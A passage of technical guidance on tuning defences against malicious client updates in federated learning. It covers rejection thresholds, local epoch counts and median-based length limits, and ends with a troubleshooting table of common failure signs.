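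5. **Repeat with new random seeds and with uneven data.** If no threshold keeps both false rejections and attack success acceptably low, keep the smaller E or change the defence.

Rules that always reject a fixed number of updates need a different check in the second step, because their rate of false rejections without an attack does not depend on E. However, E can still change which clients they reject. When Sun and colleagues allowed four rejections per round but included no malicious clients, as little as 61% of honest influence remained.

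An operator who sets length thresholds from live updates should use a fixed multiple of the median length instead of a high percentile. If 10% of clients are malicious and send very long updates, the 95th percentile of all lengths is the length of a malicious update. The median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the honest lengths, so a threshold based on it is much harder to manipulate.

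The results usually point to one of these problems:

| Problem | Signs | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too tight | Without an attack, false rejections or clipping increase with E, and training slows | Tie the threshold to the median length or distance |
| Threshold too loose | Few false rejections, but the server accepts more malicious updates as E rises | Tighten the threshold, or add a defence that uses different information |
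| Honest clients disagree because of their data | The server keeps rejecting the same clients, even after retuning | Mix neighbouring updates before aggregation, or reduce E |
| Unequal numbers of steps | Rejections follow dataset size or device speed | Give every client the same number of steps |
| Server reference no longer fits | Honest similarity to the reference falls as E rises, even without an attack | Match steps instead of epochs, collect more server data, or reduce E |
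| Stronger attack, not a weaker defence | Attack success rises by as much without the defence | Look for training settings that weaken the attack |
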